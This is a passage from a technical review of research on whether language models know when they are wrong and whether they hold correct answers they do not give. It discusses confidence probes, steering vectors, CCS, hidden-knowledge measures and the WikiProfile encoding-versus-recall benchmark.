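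Researchers have made that kind of intervention on a different behaviour, the decision whether to answer at all. For *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned SimpleQA into a test with four options. They first recorded each model's confidence in its choice, using both token probabilities and stated confidence. Then they repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and modelled the result as

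Pr(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ · confidence + β₂ · difficulty),

where difficulty was GPT-4o's accuracy on the question over 20 runs. Confidence had about ten times as much effect on abstention as alternatives such as the topic and wording of the question. Stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. So the self-report does carry some information about what the model will do.

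To test causation, they averaged Gemma 3 27B's activations over 25 questions it answered correctly with high confidence, and subtracted the average over 25 it answered correctly with low confidence. Adding the resulting vector to the activations on other questions made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more. This is stronger evidence than a probe can provide, because it shows that the model's behaviour depends on this direction in its activations.

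But the researchers defined high confidence by the gap between the model's probability for its best option and its probability for abstaining, so the vector may partly encode a tendency to pick the fifth option. In a follow-up analysis, they attribute most of the effect to a shift of confidence between the options rather than a change in the decision rule. That doesn't settle the matter, because the probability of abstaining also shifted.

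### Shared machinery for facts and uncertainty

If confidence forms along with the answer, the same parts of the network may produce both. Teplica, Liu and colleagues tested this in *SCIURus* (2025) on eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a probe on the activations at the end of the question to predict what share of the answers would be correct.

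They then used causal tracing. For a question such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?", they first ran the model normally, then ran it again with the tokens of the name replaced with zeros to remove the subject. In further runs they kept the zeros but restored the original activations at one location at a time. A location matters for recall if restoring it brings back the correct answer, and for uncertainty if restoring it brings back the probe's score.

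If the probability of the correct token and the probe's score depend on the same locations, a restoration that returns the probability halfway to normal should also return the score halfway. This rule explained more than 60% of the variation between locations in most cases. Switching off whole components gave a weaker result in the same direction, with a median of 33%.

The findings support a shared origin, with two reservations. First, the probe takes its input from the last layer at the question's final token, which is also where the model generates the first token of its answer, so some overlap was likely from the start. Second, the tracing experiment excluded questions for which the model gave the correct first token a probability of 0.05 or less, because there was almost nothing to recover. These include the confident errors that a user would most like to catch. In one such error, on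 a question about which instrument Terence Blanchard plays, the probe may have followed the path of the wrong answer.

### Could another model predict the errors as well?

The main objection to reading these results as self-knowledge is that a probe may only detect how hard a question looks. The TriviaQA results above give some reason to suspect this, since Mistral's probe had an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

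Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained one probe on a model's own activations as it read a question, to predict whether it would answer correctly. They trained other probes to make the same prediction from the activations of different models reading the same question. If the first probe does better, the model's own activations must contain information that the others lack. The main comparison used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on three factual datasets and two mathematical ones.

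On the full test sets, models' own activations had no general advantage over other models' activations in predicting their errors. Gemma's activations predicted its own errors slightly better than other models' activations did, but they were also usually the best outside predictor of Llama's and Qwen's errors. Gemma's advantage therefore apparently comes from representing questions better in general rather than from knowing more about itself.

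This does not yet rule out self-knowledge, because two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. A probe on Llama's activations could therefore predict Qwen's success by detecting Llama's own. To remove this effect, Ashuach and colleagues kept the same probes but tested them only on questions where exactly one of the two models was right. The table gives the AUROC of the probe on a model's own activations minus that of the best probe on another model's, averaged over layers. It includes a larger Qwen model added as a check.

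| Model whose errors are predicted | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, models disagree | MATH, models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.009 |

In the main comparison, a model's own activations had a statistically significant advantage in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but none in mathematics. The advantage was absent in the early layers and began to grow at about layers 10 to 15, as one would expect if it came from retrieving a stored fact. Whether a model can solve a mathematics problem seems to depend more on the problem itself, which is available to any model.

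Ashuach and colleagues put the factual advantage at about 5%. This is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that a model's own probe closes, (own − other)/(1 − other), not a five-point difference in accuracy or AUROC. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the difference of 0.034 closes 6.8% of the distance, which implies that the other model's probe scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. By the same arithmetic, the probes for Llama and Qwen2.5 scored roughly 0.50 and 0.57. When the researchers used the best layer instead of the average, the difference for Gemma rose to 0.081, but its own probe still reached only about 0.56. So each model does have some information specific to it, but on the questions where that information would be most useful, a probe that uses it scores barely above chance.

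The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the outsider, because on questions where exactly one model is right, any sign of the outsider's own success in its activations is misleading about whether the first model is right. The test is therefore good for detecting private information but poor for measuring how much that information would help in practice, for which the full test sets are a better guide.

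Ashuach and colleagues tested how much of the signal comes from the names and nouns in a question. They reduced each question to a sentence of the form "This text discusses A, B, and C", which leaves out what the question asks, and trained probes on the model's activations for that sentence. On TriviaQA, these probes kept 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance, so an AUROC of 0.74 would fall only to 0.68. A model's familiarity with a subject helps predict whether it will know facts about it, but can't distinguish easy questions from obscure ones about the same famous person.

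All of these probes read only the question. Orgad and colleagues got their best results from the answer, so it may hold more information that is private to the model. But another model could read the written answer too, so a study would need to test how well that model judges the same answer before counting any difference as self-knowledge.

### Wrong answers that look like recall

Familiarity is also a poor guide when a model is wrong about something it knows well. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. That association helps a model complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly, but it can also lead the model to say he was born in Chicago. By contrast, a model that has learned nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston has little on which to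 base an answer about her birthplace.

To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences. They blocked the flow of information from the tokens of the subject's name and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. They classed an error as *associated* with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as *unassociated* otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

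Probes on Llama detected unassociated errors with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93, depending on which activations they used, but associated errors with AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.69. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.86 for unassociated errors and 0.49 for associated ones, which is no better than chance. Training the model to decline questions also worked less well for associated errors. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new ones, but after training on associated errors, it declined only 33% of new ones.

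Associated errors are also more common on subjects people are likely to ask about. For subjects with the most visited Wikipedia pages, Llama got 52% of the completions right, 14% wrong through association and 34% wrong without it, so about three in ten errors were of the kind that is hard to detect. For the least visited subjects, the share was about one error in a hundred. A high average AUROC on a test full of obscure subjects may therefore be a poor guide to how a probe would perform on well-known ones.

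Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether the result is true. Their sorting method may exaggerate the contrast, because it picks out errors that depend on the subject at least as strongly as correct answers typically do, and so favors errors that resemble correct answers. This is less of a worry because they found the same resemblance in measurements that did not rely on blocking the subject. An AUROC of 0.69 is weak but above chance, so the activations still carry some information about truth even in these cases.

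Orgad and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They trained probes on a model's internal states during a single greedy answer to predict how it would answer the same question over 30 samples. The probes had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions on which the model would give many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for those on which it would keep giving the same wrong answer.

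### Does this amount to self-knowledge?

A probe is trained on a model's activations for many answers already marked right or wrong, so it may be able to predict errors that the model itself cannot. Its success shows that the activations contain information about likely errors, but not that the model uses that information. The abstention experiment is better evidence on whether it does than any probe, because the experiment changed what the model did.

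If the goal is only to catch mistakes, it may not matter whether a probe uses information that only the model has. A probe that recognises unfamiliar subjects will still flag many wrong answers, as long as the user has suitable labelled examples. But flagging errors does not show that a model holds a correct answer it fails to give. Orgad and colleagues come closer to testing that claim by having a probe choose among 30 answers to the same question. The question's difficulty is the same for all 30, so it cannot explain why the probe prefers one of them.

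## Does a model know correct answers that it does not give?

A model sometimes knows a correct answer that it does not give, at least by one reasonable test. In several open models, a probe can rank a correct answer above the wrong ones even though the model rarely or never produces it. It is less certain how much of this knowledge is hidden, because some of it also shows up in the model's output probabilities, and researchers have not ruled out every simpler explanation for the rest.

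### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues made an early version of the claim in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They argued that ordinary training can reward falsehoods, because a model that imitates human writing picks up common misconceptions, and a model trained to earn high ratings can learn errors that the raters don't notice. They therefore looked for a direction in the model's activations that would separate true statements from false ones, without using human labels.

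Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses questions with two possible answers. For "Are cats mammals?", they fed the model the question followed by "Yes", then the question followed by "No", and recorded the activations each time. From each "Yes" activation they subtracted the average over all the "Yes" versions, and they did the same for "No", so that the final word itself would no longer tell the two apart. They then fitted a linear probe that gives the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true, by minimising the average of

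[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second term stops the probe from giving 50% to everything. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas two values of 0.5 give 0.25. Because the probe is fitted without the correct answers, the method does not determine which end of its scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored it both ways and took the higher accuracy.

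CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2% over ten datasets and five models (excluding a sixth model, which had been trained on most of the datasets), compared with 62.8% for the models' own answers. About half of this difference came from the models' tendency to favour one of the two answers. Moving the cut-off so that they chose each answer equally often raised their accuracy to 67.2%, without using their activations.

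A test with misleading prompts gave more direct evidence of hidden knowledge. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The prompt had apparently changed the model's answers without removing the information that CCS used. However, the misleading prompt had little effect on most of the other models, so this evidence comes from one model. The test also provides little evidence about stored facts, because most of the datasets ask for things like the sentiment of a review or whether one sentence follows from another, and the prompt contains the text needed to answer.

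A more basic problem, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, is that a probe can minimize the loss equally well by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question instead of truth. For example, a probe has a loss of exactly zero if it outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an even number of words, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for all others.

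The proof shows only that such probes can exist, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what the method finds in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, prompts about film reviews, each ending with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to chance, and many probes instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert and stated her opinion of the review, which was chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

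Farquhar and colleagues concluded that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes a similar point about the subtraction step. Subtraction removes the most prominent difference between the two versions (the words "Yes" and "No"), but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. The distractions in these experiments were deliberately strong, and the methods did classify reviews well with ordinary prompts. But a researcher without labels has no simple way to tell whether such a distraction is present.

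### Ranking the possible answers

Gekhman and colleagues avoid much of this problem by training their probe on labelled answers. They also define knowledge using the full set of plausible answers to a question, because a single reply may depend on phrasing or on how the system selects tokens.

To measure knowledge of one fact, one pairs every correct answer with every plausible wrong answer. K is the share of these pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score:

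K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

This resembles an AUROC computed within a single question, except that ties count as zero. The full definition averages K over all wordings of the question, but Gekhman and colleagues used only one to limit computation. A stricter measure, K\*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

Both measures depend on the scoring method. The Volvo B58 question from the start of this report has two correct candidates and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong candidate.

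| Candidate | Correct? | Token probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Token probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW" and ranks "Volvo Buses" last, so K is 3/8. Adjusting for length lowers K to 2/8 because "BMW Group" moves just ahead of "Volvo". P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and level with "BMW Group", and ranks "Volvo" above two, so K is 5/8. The probe orders all eight pairs correctly, so its K\* is 1. K doesn't measure the size of each gap, and the probe scores "Volvo" only 0.015 above "BMW Group".

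The result also depends on which wrong answers the list includes. Gekhman and colleagues note that if the only candidates were "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all the methods would rank them correctly. They therefore took the wrong answers from the model's own samples, which included plausible ones such as "BMW".

### How large is the gap?

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 closed-book questions, which asked who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. These questions usually have one clear answer that is hard to guess. For each question, the researchers generated one answer by greedy decoding and sampled 1,000 more at temperature 1. The reference answer was missing for 64% of questions, so they added it to the list.

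A larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged which answers were correct. Its accuracy was above 99% on 1,080 hand-labelled examples, but wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1, which makes high accuracy easier to reach. About 9% of the answers it accepted on the manufacturer questions were wrong. Errors like these matter most for K\*, because one mislabelled answer can change it from 1 to 0.

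The probe was trained on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly by greedy decoding. Each question was paired with that correct answer and a wrong one sampled at a higher temperature. The model presumably knew the answers to all these questions, so the probe had to learn to distinguish right answers from wrong ones rather than familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. This is an important difference from most probes that predict errors.

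The probe shows hidden knowledge only if its average K is higher than that of every output score. Nobody can test every possible output score, so Gekhman and colleagues compared the probe with three: token probability, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). They also asked the models to state their confidence on scales such as 0 to 1 and 1 to 10, but omitted those scores because they did so poorly. The reported gap is therefore between activations and output probabilities, and would presumably be larger if measured against stated confidence.

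The probe had a higher average K than all three output scores in each of the 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best output score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma. These percentages are relative differences in K (a 40% difference could be 0.70 against 0.50), not the share of known facts that the models fail to give.

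P(True) was the best output score in every case. Llama's gap is small largely because of P(True), since the probe led the other two scores by much more. Llama can thus recognise many correct answers that it is unlikely to generate, and someone with access only to its output probabilities could detect this by proposing an answer and asking Llama whether it is right.

In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B, using 200 samples per question, the gap was 12.5%. This is close to the figure for Llama, which is a quarter of its size, so it remains unclear whether larger models have smaller gaps. The differences between models of similar size suggest that training methods or data also affect the gap.

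### Correct answers that never appear

For 56% of the questions, all of the model's 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer to the sampled answers for each of these questions and checked where the probe ranked it. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer first even though the model had not generated it in any sample.

They then counted only questions that met three conditions: no correct answer in 1,000 samples, a token probability below 0.01 for the reference answer, and a K\* of 1. This reduced the share to 7.2%. The probability condition should exclude very few questions, because an answer with a probability of 0.01 has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples. The safest estimate of the share seems to be 7% to 9%.

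Luck may contribute to these cases when the list of candidates is short, but it cannot explain the result on long lists. If all of the 9% come from the 56% of questions with no correct sample, the probe put the right answer first in about one in six of those questions. Random ordering would do equally well on a list of six candidates, like the Volvo one, but the lists were often much longer. For the questions about spouses, the numbers of answers that the researchers graded imply an average of more than 200 candidates, and random ordering would put the right answer first less than 1% of the time.

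Gekhman and colleagues compare these cases to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. They suggest that post-training may cause some of them by concentrating probability on a single answer, making other previously plausible answers very unlikely. Post-training might also favour fluent answers over accurate ones. They did not test either explanation.

The researchers had put the correct answer on the list, so the probe had to identify it, which is easier than recalling it. The result shows that the activations can contain information about whether a given answer is right even when the model almost never produces that answer. Repeated sampling alone cannot recover such an answer, even with a perfect method of choosing among the samples.

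### Correct answers among the likely tokens

A model may also fail to give a correct answer simply because another token had a slightly higher probability. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* that correct answers often appear among a model's high-probability tokens even when it gives a wrong answer or replies "unsure". In their example, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gives a high probability to the correct answer, Olympia.

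Their measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which the correct answer appears among the k most probable tokens. On questions drawn from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia, they report that Llama 3 8B scored 17.2% for the top token and 57.9% for the top five. The 57.9% doesn't fit their detailed results, which range from 36.9% for rare subjects to 48.3% for common ones, but the increase is large whichever figures are correct.

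However, it probably overstates what the model knows, because Tao and colleagues counted a token as a match if it shared any three consecutive letters with the correct answer. For example, "Olympic" would match "Olympia". This rule is so generous that the top-token score, which considers only the token that greedy decoding would choose, was 17.2%, even though Llama's greedy answers were right on only 5.1% to 9.8% of the questions.

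Accidental matches become more likely as k grows. Qwen2 1.5B, a very small model, answered only 1.2% of the questions about common subjects correctly but scored 75.3% when the measure included the top 100 tokens. With the top 100 included, Llama 3 8B scored almost as high on rare subjects as on common ones (87.1% and 90.5%), even though its accuracy was about half as high on the rare ones. Tao and colleagues take this as a sign that models store facts about rare subjects but have trouble expressing them. Accidental matches would produce the same pattern, and a comparison with randomly chosen wrong answers would show how common they are.

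Another of their experiments provides better evidence because it requires a complete answer. The prompt told the model to say "unsure" if it didn't know. When the model said "unsure", they removed the tokens for that word, along with blanks, very short tokens and common function words. They then added the most probable remaining token to the prompt and let the model continue.

This raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy on common DBpedia subjects from 11.2% to 23.0%, the largest gain in the study. Llama 3 8B gained 3.8 points on the same questions, and some other models gained almost nothing. So permission to abstain did suppress some correct answers. But the procedure also replaces many justified abstentions with wrong answers, since Llama 3 70B was still right on fewer than a quarter of the questions. The correct answers it produces may also have been guesses. Hits@k cannot distinguish a model that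 favours Olympia for good reason from one that gives some probability to every city in the state. Gekhman and colleagues' measure at least requires the correct answer to score higher than incorrect ones.

### Multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice prompt already contains the correct answer, so the model does not need to produce it. If hidden knowledge is mainly a problem of producing answers, a probe should have little advantage on multiple-choice questions about facts.

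Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) found roughly this in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*. They trained a "knowledge probe" to predict the correct option from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, then compared the probe's accuracy with that of the model's own choices. The table shows some of their results, with the probe's gain in percentage points.

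| Test | Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy | Probe's gain | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 58.8 | +21.3 | 56.7 | +19.6 |
| BBQ, questions about age | 83.2 | +9.3 | 59.9 | +29.3 |
| GSM8K | 47.8 | +2.5 | 32.6 | +4.1 |
| MMLU, humanities | 59.9 | +2.6 | 58.6 | +3.4 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 78.8 | +0.2 | 74.0 | −0.6 |
| MMLU, science and engineering | 65.2 | +0.2 | 54.7 | +0.2 |
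| ARC-Challenge | 90.9 | 0.0 | 85.0 | +0.2 |

The tests that depend most on knowledge show almost no gap. The large gaps are on TruthfulQA and on BBQ, which tests for social bias. On about half of the BBQ questions, the right response is that the answer cannot be determined. Llama chose that option 13% to 27% of the time, while the probe chose it 38% to 51%. Park and colleagues suggest that a preference for definite answers overrides the model's knowledge.

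But the probe was trained on labelled BBQ questions, so it may have learned only how often that option is correct. Similarly, a probe trained on TruthfulQA may learn what kinds of statement its writers counted as true. Either would be useful information about the test, and the model might well represent the difference between a cautious option and a definite one, but this would not show that the model had recalled a fact and then withheld it.

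Park and colleagues went further than most probing studies by changing the activations to see whether the answers followed. They trained another probe to predict which option the model would choose, and then shifted the activations by the smallest amount needed to make that probe's scores match those of the knowledge probe. In vector form, the new activations are

h′ = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(s_know − s_pred),

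where h holds the original activations, W holds the weights of the probe that predicts the model's choice, and s_know and s_pred are the scores from the two probes. A stronger version of this change, applied at six layers, raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the knowledge probe's own 76.3%. So the model's choices do depend on these directions, and changing them can make it choose the option that the probe favours.

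The effect was much smaller when the model had to write its own answer. Applying the method to Qwen raised its accuracy on open-ended TruthfulQA questions from 41.7% to 44.2%. Park and colleagues describe this as generalisation beyond multiple choice, but the 2.5-point gain is small compared with the 21-point gap they found when the model had options to choose from.

### A badly placed threshold

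Burns and colleagues' results showed that a model can appear to know less than it does because it favours one response. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that this kind of bias explains much of what other researchers call hidden knowledge.

The main task tested logic. A model read some premises and a possible conclusion and had to say whether the conclusion followed, replying only YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and half contained one change that made them invalid. Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, replied YES every time, so it was right 50% of the time. Yet a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even on forms of argument that were absent from the probe's training data.

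Villuri and colleagues then examined the raw scores the model gives to YES and NO. Greedy decoding restricted to these two tokens picks the one with the higher score, so the model answers YES whenever the margin m = z(YES) − z(NO) is above zero. The margin was above zero for every conclusion, but it tended to be higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887. Most of the information in the activations had therefore reached the output scores, but it was lost when decoding turned every positive margin into the same answer.

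They corrected this by moving the cut-off from zero to about 2.93. They chose the value that worked best for 29 forms of argument, tested it on the thirtieth, and repeated this for every form. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the cut-off at the median margin worked equally well and required knowing only that half of the conclusions were valid. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because it shifted the margins so that they centred on zero.

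| Model | Accuracy of replies | With fitted cut-off | AUROC, margin | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 50.0% | 81.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3 4B | 93.2% | 92.7% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8% | 94.2% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

For the two larger models, the probe was barely better than the margin. The 8-billion-parameter model still did worse than the smaller one when it could reply freely, because 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO. Using the margin instead of its free replies also avoided this problem.

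The margin sometimes missed more of what the probe could find. Villuri and colleagues also described an ant's moves on a grid and asked the 0.6-billion-parameter model whether the ant ended at a certain position. On short paths, the probe had an AUROC of 0.704 and the margin 0.587, a larger difference than in the logic task. Both scores were low, but this is their cleanest test because the proposed position alone gave no clue to whether it was correct. In the logic task, a probe still had an AUROC of 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises, so much of its signal came from how plausible the conclusion sounded.

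When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of judging them, a classifier that used ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness as well as a probe of the model's activations or better. For the 4-billion-parameter model under strict grading, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. Many of the wrong answers were fragments, which could be spotted from the text alone. A study of generated text should therefore show that its probe predicts correctness better than a classifier that uses only the visible text.

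### Does the objection apply to factual recall?

Villuri and colleagues cite Gekhman and colleagues' experiment but did not rerun it with their own controls, and neither did any other study described here. Logical verification is also a different task from recalling who wrote a book. Still, parts of the objection can be checked against the original experiment's design.

A badly placed threshold cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K depends only on the order of the candidate answers to a single question, and moving a threshold doesn't change that order. Their comparison also included the kind of margin that Villuri and colleagues recommend. They computed P(True) from the raw scores of only two option letters, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect", so it equals σ(z(correct) − z(incorrect)) and ranks answers in the same order as the margin. The probe still ranked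 them better in all 12 combinations.

The probe is also unlikely to have learned the tested facts from its training data, because the researchers used different people, products and works in the training and test questions. They also trained classifiers on only the words of the question and answer, without the model's activations. These classifiers got at least 95% of the training examples right but performed at chance on new questions, with accuracies of 49% to 51%. When the test contained one correct and one wrong answer per question, a probe on the activations got 64% right, which is clearly above chance but far from reliable for judging individual answers.

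The text classifiers partly guard against the problem of visible features, and short names offer fewer such clues than written conclusions. But the classifiers were not designed to measure features like length or completeness. The correct answers in the probe's training data came from greedy decoding and the wrong ones from sampling at temperature 2, which tends to produce stranger text, so the probe could have learned to favour answers that look normal. This matters most when the correct answer never appeared in the samples. In those cases the researchers took the correct answer from a database, while the model wrote all the wrong ones, so a difference in style could help the probe identify the correct answer.

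It would also be useful to test the probe without the question, as Villuri and colleagues did with the premises. If the question is who wrote a book, a probe might give higher scores to names that belong to authors, whatever the book is. The text classifiers could not learn this about names they had never seen, but a language model's activations may well contain it. If the probe ranked the candidates equally well without the question, its success would not be evidence that the model knew the answer.

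The comparison also favours the probe, because the researchers trained it on 2,000 labelled questions but used the output scores without any training. A fairer comparison would use a small classifier trained on the same questions to combine token probability, P(True) and answer length. If that classifier closed most of the gap, much of the "hidden" knowledge would be available to anyone with access to output probabilities. The finding that P(True) ranks answers better than token probability doesn't have this weakness, since neither score needs training. The evidence that these models can recognise correct answers they are unlikely to generate is therefore stronger than the evidence that their activations contain further knowledge.

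## Are the facts that frontier models miss stored in them?

Frontier models appear to store most of the Wikipedia facts they get wrong. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro can reproduce 95% to 98% of the facts in a 2026 benchmark when given the text that precedes them, but often fail to give the same facts when asked ordinary questions. This is good evidence that many errors are failures of recall. However, the benchmark probably exaggerates how many, and it offers little evidence about facts that few documents mention.

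Calderon and colleagues' test uses only the text a model writes, unlike the experiments on hidden knowledge, so it also works on proprietary models.

### Encoding and recall

Calderon and colleagues define a fact as a statement linking two entities, in the order a source text mentions them. Their example comes from a passage about the English rock band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" is a direct question, because the answer comes second in the text. Asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk is a reverse question.

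To test for encoding, they show the model the passage up to the point just before the answer ("Oasis played their first gig on 14 August 1991 at") and have it continue. Chat models don't always continue a text as expected, so a second task puts the direct question after the same passage. The model responds to each task eight times at temperature 1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the responses. If *c* are correct and *i* are incorrect, the grade is

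g = c / (c + i),

which leaves out responses that are too vague to mark. A fact counts as encoded if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks. It counts as known only if g is above 0.5 on all four ordinary questions, which are a direct and a reverse question in two wordings each.

The model does the encoding tasks without thinking, but attempts the four questions both with and without it. Each fact then falls into one of five profiles. For the Boardwalk fact, they would look like this:

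- **Direct recall:** the model completes the passage and answers all four questions without thinking.
- **Recall with thinking:** it completes the passage but needs to think before it can answer all four questions, perhaps by first writing down what it can recall of the band's early years in Manchester.
- **Recall failure:** it completes the passage but fails at least one of the four questions even with thinking. A model that can say where Oasis first played, but can't name the band that first played at the Boardwalk, fits this profile.
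- **Encoding failure:** it can neither complete the passage nor answer all four questions.
- **Inference without encoding:** it can't complete the passage but answers all four questions with thinking, for example by reasoning that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played.

### Results for 13 models

Calderon and colleagues built the WikiProfile benchmark from 2,150 facts in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. They tested 13 models on it and collected about 4.5 million responses. The table gives the percentage of facts with each profile for six of the models.

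| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

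The first three columns add up to the share of facts that a model encodes, which is 98% for Gemini 3 Pro and 95% for GPT-5. Without thinking, these two models failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts despite encoding them. With thinking, the figures fell to 11% and 12%. (The paper's introduction gives 25% to 33% for the first pair, but its detailed results and the summary that Calderon and colleagues published in August 2026 support 26% to 34%.)

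Larger Gemma models encode many more facts, but they don't recall all of the additional ones. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of the facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. If the test for encoding is sound, more parameters would therefore do little to reduce the errors that frontier models still make on these facts.

### Rare facts

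Earlier studies found that models do badly on rare facts and usually concluded that the models had not stored them. To test this, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages. GPT-5 encoded 98.4% of the popular facts and 90.7% of the rare ones. Without thinking, it recalled 77.8% of the popular facts it had encoded, but only 52.9% of the rare ones. GPT-5 could therefore reproduce in context most of the rare facts it failed to recall.

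The encoding gap between rare and popular facts is small partly because scores are close to 100%, which leaves little room for a difference. Rarity increases the failure rate proportionally more for encoding than for recall. GPT-5 was almost six times as likely to fail to encode a rare fact as a popular one (9.3% against 1.6%), but only about twice as likely to fail to recall one it had encoded (47.1% against 22.2%). In the three smallest Gemma models, which score far below 100%, the recall gap was not substantially larger than the encoding gap. So rare facts are harder both to store and to recall, and frontier models fail mostly at recall because they have stored nearly everything in this benchmark.

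Page views are only a rough measure of how often a fact appears in training text, since a popular article can contain obscure details. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) concludes that a model's knowledge of a fact depends on how many training documents state it and attach it to the right name. It finds that page views are a better proxy for this number than citation counts. Calderon and colleagues expect a more direct measure to strengthen the pattern they found.

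### Reverse questions

A model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer "What is B?" Berglund and colleagues named this the *reversal curse* in a 2024 paper. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives the usual explanation. A model that reads from left to right learns from such a sentence to predict B from A, but isn't directly trained to predict A from B.

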